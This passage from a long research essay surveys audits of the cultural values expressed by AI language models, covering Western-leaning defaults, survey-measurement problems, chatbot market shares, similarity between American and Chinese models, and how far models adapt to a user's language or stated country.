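OpenAI has long since replaced all of these models. Audits from 2025 and 2026 find much the same lean in their successors and competitors.

In Liu and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, was closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and farthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). On a question with four options, its answers would differ from Americans' by about a third of a step on average, and from Egyptians' by nearly two-thirds.

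A country where opinion is very mixed can appear close to almost any model. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by checking how close each country's answers were to the average of all countries' answers. DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as that average was. It was closer than the average to some rich countries and farther from most other countries, including Egypt, Libya and Chile.

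GPT-5 had the best average match of the eight models. But Liu and colleagues' scores for Germany and China, from questions in English with no country named, show who gained most from OpenAI's improvements:

| Model | Germany | China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.799 | 0.782 | 0.018 |
| GPT-4 | 0.847 | 0.815 | 0.032 |
| GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.048 |

The match improved for both Germany and China, but more for Germany, so the difference widened. Two countries are too few to establish a worldwide trend, though all eight models, including the Chinese ones, were closer to Germany than to China.

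Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map study in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, using twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Most were small open-weight models, but the set also included Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten all landed on the self-expression side, but far apart. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were about 5.2 units from each other, farther than GPT-4o was from Jordan in the earlier study.

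*More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes a larger exercise by *The Economist*, which gave the World Values Survey's questions to 25 frontier models. Most again fell on the self-expression side, and they were again widely scattered. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were the farthest out.

Audits that used other questions broadly agree. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a 40-item questionnaire on basic values and found that Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek all gave high priority to benevolence and to concern for people in general. *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) tested models from the United States, China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates on 45 survey items and found that the American model was the most liberal. MacAndrew (2026), in *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?*, an interview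 with Atari, reports that Atari's team got largely the same result when it repeated its own test with newer models and with questions in Spanish.

The lean has persisted in the same direction, and the evidence that it has shrunk is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closer to the middle of the map than GPT-4o, but one model is not enough to show a trend, and its answers varied a good deal with the wording. The audits also use different questions and scales, so their scores can't form a single series. The newest models they tested date from the first half of 2026.

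### Values and knowledge

A Western default is not simply a sign of ignorance about the rest of the world. A model with Dutch values by default may still describe a Nigerian wedding accurately. GPT-4o must have had a fair amount of information about Jordanian opinion, since its answers came so close to that opinion when the prompt named Jordan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that most of the models it tested did more than 10 per cent better on questions about local culture when the prompt named the culture.

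Models' knowledge of different societies' values is also flawed. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) reports that models are good at placing countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map but unreliable about how those countries' values have changed. A model that correctly describes Nigerian values in 2005 may give advice that young Nigerians now find old-fashioned. PsyPost describes a study that compared models' moral judgements with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The models overestimated how much Westerners cared about moral principles and underestimated how much other people did.

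The broadest test of cultural knowledge is *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. It covered eight models, 170 countries and nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. In each domain, the researchers asked a model the same question about every country, such as what its national dish is, and recorded the probability the model gave each possible answer. They then calculated how similar the answers were for every pair of countries and used the results to build a network of countries for each domain.

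Two numbers described the shape of each network: how many distinct patterns it contained and how much countries shared them. Currencies have many patterns and little sharing, while religions have few patterns and divide countries into blocs. Food should have many patterns and a lot of sharing, because neighbours have ingredients and dishes in common. Jollof rice, for instance, is a dish of Senegal, Ghana and Nigeria.

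*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes how researchers set a human standard to compare models against. Eighty people from 16 regions of the world ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They ranked national dishes and currency among the most country-specific and convenience foods among the least. All eight models treated food much as they treated currency, as if each country's cooking were unrelated to its neighbours'. Larger models were no better, and Llama's 8-billion-parameter version did better than its 70-billion-parameter one.

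The human standard is based on people's expectations, not on records of what anyone eats. The researchers also tested only open-weight models in English. But their measure did predict how well models performed in 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes. The Llama models, which had reproduced the human patterns well, asked better questions about the user and suggested more suitable dishes. Volunteers who read a sample of the conversations agreed with the ranking but found the recipes repetitive and clichéd.

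### How far to trust the surveys

Pollsters wrote these questions for people, who usually have an opinion about God or abortion before anyone asks. A model may not have a settled opinion, and the question format can produce one that would not otherwise appear. Nguyen and Ahmad, for example, required models to reply with a score or a category and no reasoning. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues used an online political quiz to show that models often answered differently when they could reply freely than when they had to choose an option.

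In Nguyen and Ahmad's audit, a small Llama model refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model tuned on Arabic text, refused to answer the one on national pride. Because countries differ sharply on such questions, refusals remove some of the most informative answers. Tao and colleagues told models to answer as "an average human being", so the answers may be estimates of what most people think and not the models' own views. If so, the estimates are poor, because they are close to Finnish values, which are not those of the average person.

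Small changes in wording also affect the values models express. Johnson (2026) found in *Measuring the Machine* that PaLM, a Google model from 2022, answered a question about religion differently depending on whether it used the word "important", "unimportant", or both, and in which order. When Nguyen and Ahmad varied the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly to combative, one model moved 2.4 units across the map, as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, though usually by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

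The order of the options can distort results even more. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave an American census survey to about forty models in 2023 and found that many favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the answers became close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly divided opinions, and a researcher could mistake this resemblance for cultural affinity.

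Nguyen and Ahmad added the effect of rewording the questions to the random variation between runs. The total was larger than the differences between models in 42 per cent of their 117 combinations of model and question. They conclude that the lean towards Western values may come as much from the ten English questions as from the models.

Their figures better support a narrower conclusion, that the noise is too large compared with the differences between models to put much weight on a claim that one model is slightly more Western than another. But the ratio of noise to those differences will be high whenever the models closely resemble one another, even if all of them are far from Jordan. Noise alone would also scatter the models in all directions, and all ten that they could place were on the same side of the map. Atari and colleagues' 262 items, Liu and colleagues' 144 and the shampoo test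 gave similar results with quite different material.

Another objection is that many audits reduce a country to its average. Suppose half of a country's people say religion is very important to them and half say it is not at all important. Their average falls in the middle of the scale, so a model that always answered in the middle would look like a perfect match. Liu and colleagues' measure handles this better. If the model split its answers equally between "rather" and "not very" important, it would score only 0.67. But their method has a weakness, because a model that gives percentages may be forecasting a poll rather than revealing what it would tell a user.

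Models often make a society look more united than it is, though not on every subject. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, told ten models which country to represent and compared the spread of their answers with that of real respondents in ten countries. On religion and corruption, the models usually gave the same typical answer as the country's people but agreed with one another more than the people did. On happiness, they agreed less.

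The most serious doubt is whether a model's survey answers predict its behaviour. People's answers predict some of what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of models. A model might rate obedience as unimportant in children on a survey and still advise a worried father to be stricter.

Some newer audits therefore replace the questionnaire with scenarios. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns the map's ten questions into situations in which somebody has to act, and uses the probability of each choice to place the model on the map. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* scored 840 replies that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to personal dilemmas, such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. All three gave individualist advice, much as the surveys would suggest. The prompts mentioned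 the user's country, so the result also depends on how well the models adapt to it.

### What "Western" leaves out

The early audits differ on which country the models resemble most. Atari and colleagues found that it was the United States, while Tao and colleagues found that it was usually a small country in northern Europe. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Several of the map's ten questions concern religion, sexuality and national pride, on which Americans are more traditional than Swedes or Finns, so a model that reproduced average American opinion would not have been placed next to Finland.

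Atari and colleagues found that GPT's resemblance to a country had a correlation of 0.85 with both the country's income per person and its score on the United Nations' index of health, education and income. The correlation with cultural distance from the United States was weaker, at −0.70. The comparison is rough because the measures may not have covered the same countries, but it suggests that a country's wealth and education matter at least as much as its cultural similarity to the United States.

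Evidence from within countries fits this too. Santurkar and colleagues had already found that tuned models' answers were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had five open-weight models answer the map's questions as people in various occupations. Occupations related to authority, public order, trade or religion moved the answers away from the Western self-expression group more often than other occupations did.

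National averages alone can't establish whose values a model expresses. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises cultural tests for treating each country's culture as uniform, and cites a test that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. A single score can also hide large differences between questions. Johnson's versions of PaLM were near Spain and Luxembourg on the map overall, but on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours, the model was closest to Russia and Vietnam.

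A better test would divide the survey's respondents within each country by education, religion and politics, which the survey already records, and look for the groups that a model resembles most. If a secular lawyer in Lagos were closer to the models than a Baptist farmer in Texas, it would be misleading to call the models' values American.

Moving a model's default towards the world average would not improve it in every respect. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia) compared five older models' survey answers with both the values of WEIRD countries and human-rights principles. A model that moves away from WEIRD values may also move away from human-rights principles, since a majority in some societies may reject equal rights for women or for gay people. A developer who wanted a less Western default would have to decide whether to follow the majority on those questions.

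## How few the suppliers are and how alike their models

A model that defaults to values near Finland's has no direct effect on people who use another model. The convergence argument about a "handful of developers" therefore involves the empirical claims that most people use a few companies' models and that rival models give much the same answers.

### Who uses which model

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half for the first time in 2026 (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026), but its main rivals also come from California. *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the research firm Sensor Tower's figures for the end of May. ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent and more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 per cent. No other assistant reached 5 per cent, and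 the top three took 89 per cent of the time people spent in such apps. The shares seem to come from adding up every app's monthly users, so a person who used both ChatGPT and Gemini would count twice.

ChatGPT's lead is much larger when measured by visits. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had about 81 per cent of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Both estimates could be roughly right if many people have a second chatbot that they seldom open.

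Worldwide totals hide large differences between countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 63.4 per cent in Singapore and 48.6 per cent in Norway. These estimates come from Microsoft's own usage data, adjusted for the devices people own, and they don't show which models people used.

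The clearest national differences involve DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives away its chatbot and its models' weights. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share in late 2025: 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus and 49 per cent in Cuba. Its share was low in North America and Europe. The Chinese figure is probably too high, since the Chinese tracker QuestMobile ranked ByteDance's chatbot Doubao ahead of DeepSeek by August 2025. Microsoft also sells a rival assistant and has banned its staff from using DeepSeek. But the broad pattern is plausible, because American companies restrict or withhold their services in several countries where DeepSeek is popular.

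DeepSeek has also spread in Africa, partly because of promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). In many places DeepSeek was the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones. The woman in Lagos might therefore ask a Chinese model about her brother's fees without having chosen it.

Chinese models look much stronger in figures for software that developers build on models they didn't make. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. In the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens through it and American models 18.97 trillion, out of a total of 172 trillion. These figures come from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article doesn't explain the remaining 66 trillion.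 OpenRouter's figures also exclude people who use ChatGPT directly or buy access from OpenAI, and a few programs that process long documents can use more tokens than many people asking for advice.

Nobody has a full count of open-weight use, because companies that run such models themselves don't have to report it. A Nigerian bank's chatbot, for example, may run on a retuned Chinese model under the bank's own name. A handful of companies supply the chatbots that people open by name. More companies supply the models behind other software, though most of them are in the same two countries.

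### Selling the whole stack

The American government has begun to promote these exports. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for areas such as education, health care, and farming. Each group must name the countries or regions it wants to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, investment, and diplomatic help.

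The order's stated aims are to get American technologies, standards and "governance models" adopted worldwide and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

Much of this resembles Schiller's account of broadcasting, in which poor countries got foreign programmes along with their television systems. An education ministry that buys a complete AI package because it needs the computing power may also get an American company's chatbot, with its default values. But the state is more prominent here than in Schiller's account, because the export order makes the link between commerce and national power official policy.

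The order is evidence of intent, but it doesn't establish how many countries will buy the packages or how their citizens will use them. It isn't about family, religion or sexuality, the subjects on which models differ most from people in countries like Jordan, so any influence on those would be a side effect of the sale. China's government and companies have similar ambitions, and Microsoft describes the two countries as racing to promote their own models abroad.

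### Whether rival models give the same answers

Having several suppliers helps preserve differences only if their products differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in their answers to requests with no single right answer, such as writing a slogan or a short story. They collected about 26,000 of these requests from real conversations with GPT-4 and chose 100 for the test. They ran more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, with settings that encourage variety.

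To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar content get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two texts measures how closely their lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match exactly and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

A single model's answers to the same request were often very similar. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and their country of origin seemed to matter little. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared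 it to a river.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 that the 25 models gave to each request. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one.

### The dispute over the hivemind

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. The original study's baseline was the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two sensible descriptions of an iPhone case will be more alike than that, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary and are about the same length.

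A fairer reference point is how similar two answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this using the answers that the original study's researchers could share, which came from 43 models. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, by having a language model read them and by clustering their embeddings.

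| Pairs of answers to the same request | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different ideas, separated by a language model | 20% |
| Different ideas, separated by clustering | 32% |
| All pairs, as the original study reported them | 61% |

So a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea. But the original pairs exceed that score 1.9 to 3.1 times as often as pairs with different ideas, which means some of the effect remains.

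The surviving effect is weaker evidence about rival models than it seems, because the 61 per cent comes from the part of the original study that compared each model's answers with its own other answers. It therefore mainly reflects models repeating themselves. For different models, the best available comparison is between their average scores, 0.71 to 0.82, and the typical score for two different ideas, 0.70 to 0.72. On this rough comparison, the least similar models are no closer than two different ideas would be, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are clearly closer.

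The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. Eight falls between 22 and the original study's comparison point of one model, and nobody knows what the count would be for 25 varied writers.

They don't dispute that models often compare time to a river. The comparison appeared in 80.5 per cent of 750 new answers from 15 models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and in 90.2 per cent of 2,150 answers from the original study. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it makes models' answers look more alike than they usually are. The wording of the request also matters. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent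 to about 35 per cent, though the number of different ideas did not clearly increase.

Neither study includes a human baseline, a set of answers that people wrote to the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than those of the writers they might replace. People have compared time to a river since at least the ancient Greek philosopher Heraclitus. If 80 per cent of people would also choose the river, the models are reproducing an old human habit, but if only 30 per cent would, a society that got its metaphors from chatbots would lose much of their variety. Even identical answers don't necessarily show a loss of variety, since most English speakers would complete "as busy as a" with "bee".

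To test for convergence, researchers would need a separate baseline for each society. Suppose most people in Lagos favour one image of time and most people in Stockholm favour another. If researchers pooled the two cities' answers, the baseline would look varied, and a model that always chose Stockholm's image would look narrow. The pooled baseline would not show that the model had kept the image favoured in Stockholm and replaced the one favoured in Lagos.

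Baselines of human answers are becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with three requests but did not use the results, because they suspected that AI had written most of the supposedly human answers. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that models are diverse either.

Both studies used English requests, many of them for creative writing. Cultural imperialism is about values, and two models that describe iPhone cases in the same words could still give conflicting answers about divorce.

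### American and Chinese models on values

If a model's values came mainly from the country where it was built, American and Chinese models should differ roughly as Americans and Chinese people do. The first large comparison seemed to support this. In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four models from each country 900 questions about decisions, such as how a professor should award a bonus point for completing course evaluations. All four American models rewarded each student who sent in a form. Three of the four Chinese models rewarded the whole class if enough students took part.

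A panel of language models scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. The American and Chinese models differed on seven, but showed no clear difference on accepting unequal power or avoiding uncertainty. For example, when asked about a flaw in a senior leader's plan, GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 both advised raising it tactfully. The scores below include people's results from an international survey published in 2004.

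| Dimension | American models | Chinese models | Americans | Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to family and employer | 4.51 | 5.10 | 5.77 | 5.09 |
| Equality between the sexes | 6.83 | 6.23 | 5.06 | 3.68 |
| Kindness and generosity | 6.29 | 5.27 | 5.53 | 5.32 |
| Acceptance of unequal power | 2.45 | 2.53 | 2.85 | 3.10 |

These figures only partly fit the idea that models inherit their countries' values. Both groups of models favoured equality between the sexes more than people in either country did, and the Chinese models were far closer to the American models than to Chinese people. The Chinese models also scored higher on loyalty than the American ones, which fits the usual stereotype better than it fits the survey, where Americans scored higher than Chinese people.

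The scoring raises further doubts. Karinshak and colleagues weighted the panel's votes to match a sample of human ratings, which left the two Chinese judges with almost no influence. The formula also subtracted 0.37 points from every answer in Chinese, slightly more than the difference between the two groups on assertiveness. Because the American models answered in English and the Chinese ones in Chinese, the study can't separate the effect of a model's origin from that of the language it answered in.

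*The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* reported an even sharper contrast. GPT-4's advice to an engineer called Meiling was to put her career-making project first, while the Chinese model's was to help her team. But the study asked each question only once, and its description of the method doesn't make clear which Chinese model it used.

Newer work with more models suggests the opposite. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two questionnaires to ten American and ten Chinese models, running each survey 20 times. One covered moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The other consisted of 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce or tax-cheating can be justified. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries.

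All the models that could be compared gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, this lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models than in the American ones, and on the moral questionnaire it was no smaller. The models' and Americans' answers were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents' answers, and less accepting of hitting children. On average, the Chinese models' answers were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American models' answers.

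The study's main comparison on the World Values Survey leaves out five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they refused some of the questions. The study also compared models with only the American and Chinese publics, so a model closest to Finland would have come out as American. But *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reached a similar result with a different questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5 matched American answers closely and Chinese answers poorly. GPT-4, an older American model, gave answers closer to Chinese ones when asked in English.

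Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) disagree, concluding in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the countries that made them. They asked two American and two Chinese models to accept or reject 281 claims from a debating website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Their main chart exaggerates the distance between the two groups of models because it uses only the claims on which the groups responded differently. But this selection doesn't explain why the differences ran in the same direction as those between the American and Chinese publics.

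The pattern is much weaker across all the relevant claims. On a scale of individualism from −2 to 2, GPT-4.1 scored 0.15 in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both scored 0.13 in Chinese. On other dimensions, Qwen's answers fitted the Chinese profile fairly well, but DeepSeek's were often closer to those of the American models.

### Politics is different

The two countries' models differ more clearly on politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and compared how favourable the descriptions were. The results differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. Chinese models made mainly for the home market also differed from those made for users abroad.

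How much models differ can depend on the language and subject together. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared how DeepSeek and four American models rated the acceptability of people's behaviour in various dilemmas. In Mandarin, DeepSeek was stricter than the American models in dilemmas involving institutions and more lenient in those between individuals. In English, it was only slightly stricter about institutions. The study suggests that this pattern comes from rules about particular content in DeepSeek's Mandarin training rather than from a general Chinese outlook. China's requirement that models uphold socialist values would give a developer a reason to train a model this way.

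American models don't simply repeat American foreign policy. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly had adopted over its history. All four ended up farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council. The three American models were closest to Russia, and DeepSeek was closest to France. The study attributes the distance from the United States partly to broad statements about aid, self-determination and arms control, which models tend to support but American diplomats often reject as part of a larger package.

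This counts against any simple version of the thesis in which American models transmit their government's views. It is less of a problem for Schiller, who thought commerce could spread a way of life without official messages. American and Chinese models seem to have much the same outlook on private morality, while their origin seems to matter more on political leaders and institutions. This division is only a reasonable guess, though, because the studies used different models and methods.

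### Why Chinese models might resemble American ones

Shared training text is one likely reason, since a Chinese company that wants a strong model can't easily do without English web pages. Tuning may also push models in the same direction. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that avoiding harm is close to the value of "care" measured in their moral questionnaire. Americans rated care much higher than Chinese respondents did, so a Chinese company could move its model closer to American views just by following standard safety practice.

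A third possibility is that developers train their models on their rivals' output, a practice called *distillation*. It is a cheap way to make a smaller model perform like a larger one, and the smaller model may pick up some of the larger one's values along with its skills. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek's chatbot has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and machine-written text as possible reasons for the resemblance they found, but they didn't test either.

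If distillation partly explains why the models are alike, American influence is reaching Chinese users through a practice that an American company objects to. That fits Schiller's view that cultural influence needs no plan, but not his account of who profits from it. If two models agree only because both learned from the same web pages, neither company has influenced the other. Outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributes because the leading developers don't publish their full training data.

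### Two camps

Suppose the world divided into one group of countries that used American models and another that used Chinese ones. We can use the earlier formula to see what could happen in an invented example where the first group's model has a default of 2, the second group's has a default of 8, neither model adapts to its users, and uptake is 0.1.

| Society | Model's default | Starting position | New position |
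|---|---|---|---|
| First camp, A | 2 | 3 | 2.9 |
| First camp, B | 2 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Second camp, C | 8 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Second camp, D | 8 | 7 | 7.1 |

The gap within each camp shrinks from 2 to 1.8, while the gap between the camps' averages grows from 2 to 2.4. Societies B and C start with identical values and end up 0.6 apart only because they buy from different suppliers. A study of societies within one camp would find convergence, while a study comparing B with C would find divergence.

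The camps move apart only if their models' defaults are farther apart than the camps themselves. If both models had a default of 5, the gap between the camps' averages would shrink to 1.8 as well. Haslett and colleagues' results suggest that the defaults are fairly close on divorce, sex and the punishment of children, so a family in Chengdu that asks DeepSeek for advice may get much the same nudge as a family in Chicago that asks ChatGPT. The camps are more likely to diverge on politics, where the models differ more.

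It also requires each country to stay with one camp's models. Belarus and Cuba come close, but few people there used AI in late 2025. In much of Africa the two camps are competing for the same users. A Nigerian whose phone came with DeepSeek may use ChatGPT at work, and would then be drawn towards a point between the two defaults.

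## How far models adjust to the user's language and country

Viewers of *Dallas* all saw the same episode, but two people who ask a chatbot about the same family problem may get different answers. The model can respond to the language they write in, the country they mention, subtler hints about who they are, anything it has stored about them, and the opinions they express. If models used these cues well, their Western default would hardly matter. Adaptation in the earlier formula would be close to 1, and a chatbot built in California would leave the gap between Nigerian and Swedish values almost unchanged.

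### Writing in another language

A message in Danish nearly always comes from somebody with ties to Denmark, so Danish is about as strong a cue to national values as a language can be. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested six models from Google and OpenAI, including GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, Portuguese and English, without naming a country. They asked each model, for example, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down their answers, rather than to give its own opinion. They then checked whether the positions popular in these imaginary surveys were also popular in real ones.

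In Dutch, five of the six models made up survey respondents whose values were closer to Americans' than to those of the Dutch. Three models did the same in Danish, and none did in Portuguese, where the comparison was with Portugal and Brazil. Models that were better at a language didn't reliably match its speakers more closely. Google's models matched them better as their command of the language improved, but OpenAI's did so only in English, and in Dutch their match got worse. Even the best matches were weak, with correlations of about 0.4, partly because a model's made-up surveys varied much more from one run to the next than repeated samples of real people would.

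*Multilingual != Multicultural* covers only European languages, and its models are old. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) covers ten models, including Chinese and French ones, and eleven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Native speakers checked the translations, and the models gave 332,640 answers to 63 survey questions. For 23 questions from the World Values Survey, the researchers calculated how closely a model's answers rose and fell with people's answers from country to country. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the language changed, and 0.38 when the prompt was in the local language and also asked for the view of, for example, an Egyptian person. The best result, 0.44, came from naming the nationality in English.

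Switching the language changed the models' answers about as much as naming a nationality did, but much of this change had little to do with real differences between countries. For example, acceptance of homosexuality varies widely among the eleven countries, but when only the language changed, the models' answers hardly varied and were accepting in most languages.

Some of the variation may come from how the survey questions are translated. The English version uses the term "casual sex", while the official German translation describes intercourse with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one describes sex outside marriage. A model could therefore answer differently in each language even if its opinions were the same in all three.

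Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked directly at the gaps between countries. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether thirteen acts, including divorce, bribery and political violence, can be justified. They asked in the languages interviewers had used in each country and weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. For Nigeria, the weights were about 55 per cent English, 28 per cent Hausa, 14 per cent Yoruba and 3 per cent Igbo.

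Western countries and the rest of the world differed less in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences within each group tended to be slightly larger. The gap narrowed mainly on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's answers stayed within the range of Western opinion in every language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do.

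This pattern would make societies more alike if people adopted the model's answers. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the error. One passage describes the model as stricter on these personal matters than people outside the West, while another implies it is more permissive. The second fits better with the rest of the paper, because people in Western countries are generally more accepting of such acts.

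A user's language is also a poor guide to where they live. Someone writing in Spanish could be in Madrid or La Paz, and a user in Lagos probably writes in English.

### Saying where you are from

A Nigerian user could tell the model where she is from. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a statement changes a model's answers. The researchers put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. Some prompts changed only the language. Others began with a statement such as "I am from Kenya", told the model to answer as if it were from that country, or asked how it thought someone from there would answer.

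For each question, the researchers measured how far the model's ordinary English answer was from the local public's answers, and then how far the new answer was. Dividing the improvement by the starting distance gives the share of the gap that each prompt closed:

| Model | Local language only | "I am from…" | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
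| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

A negative figure means the answers moved away from local opinion. The models did react to the user's country. GPT-5.4's answers shifted by 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ended up only 0.007 closer to local opinion, because moves towards and away from it almost cancelled out.

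These percentages understate how far the models adapted. Each model gave a single answer, while a public's answers are spread out, so no model could have closed the whole gap. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's people call religion very important, 20 per cent rather important and 10 per cent not very important. "Very important" is the closest answer a model could give, but it would still be 0.13 away from that public on the researchers' scale.

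It is also debatable whether the second prompt should have changed the answers. The instructions were to choose the option that best matched the model's own view, and a person with settled views on God wouldn't change them on learning that the questioner was Kenyan. The test shows that a stated country has little effect on the opinions models give, but not that it has little effect on their advice.

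The models clearly hold more information about other countries than they use when a user mentions one. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* asked newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each answer to the Inglehart–Welzel map's ten questions. With no country named, the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's actual position. Naming the country reduced this distance by 60 to 70 per cent, to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. The average country is 0.40 units from the map's centre. These figures aren't directly comparable with Wedgwood and colleagues', because percentages can match a divided public in a way that a single answer can't. But in Wedgwood and colleagues' own test, asking for a prediction also worked best for every model except Claude.

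The models did better with large, well-known contrasts. Predictions for Jordan, Egypt, India and China improved a lot, while those for Britain, Canada and the United States improved little or got worse. Religion was the easiest subject to predict, and trust in institutions was among the hardest. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than Indians report, and did not predict the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents express.

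### Advice to people in ten countries

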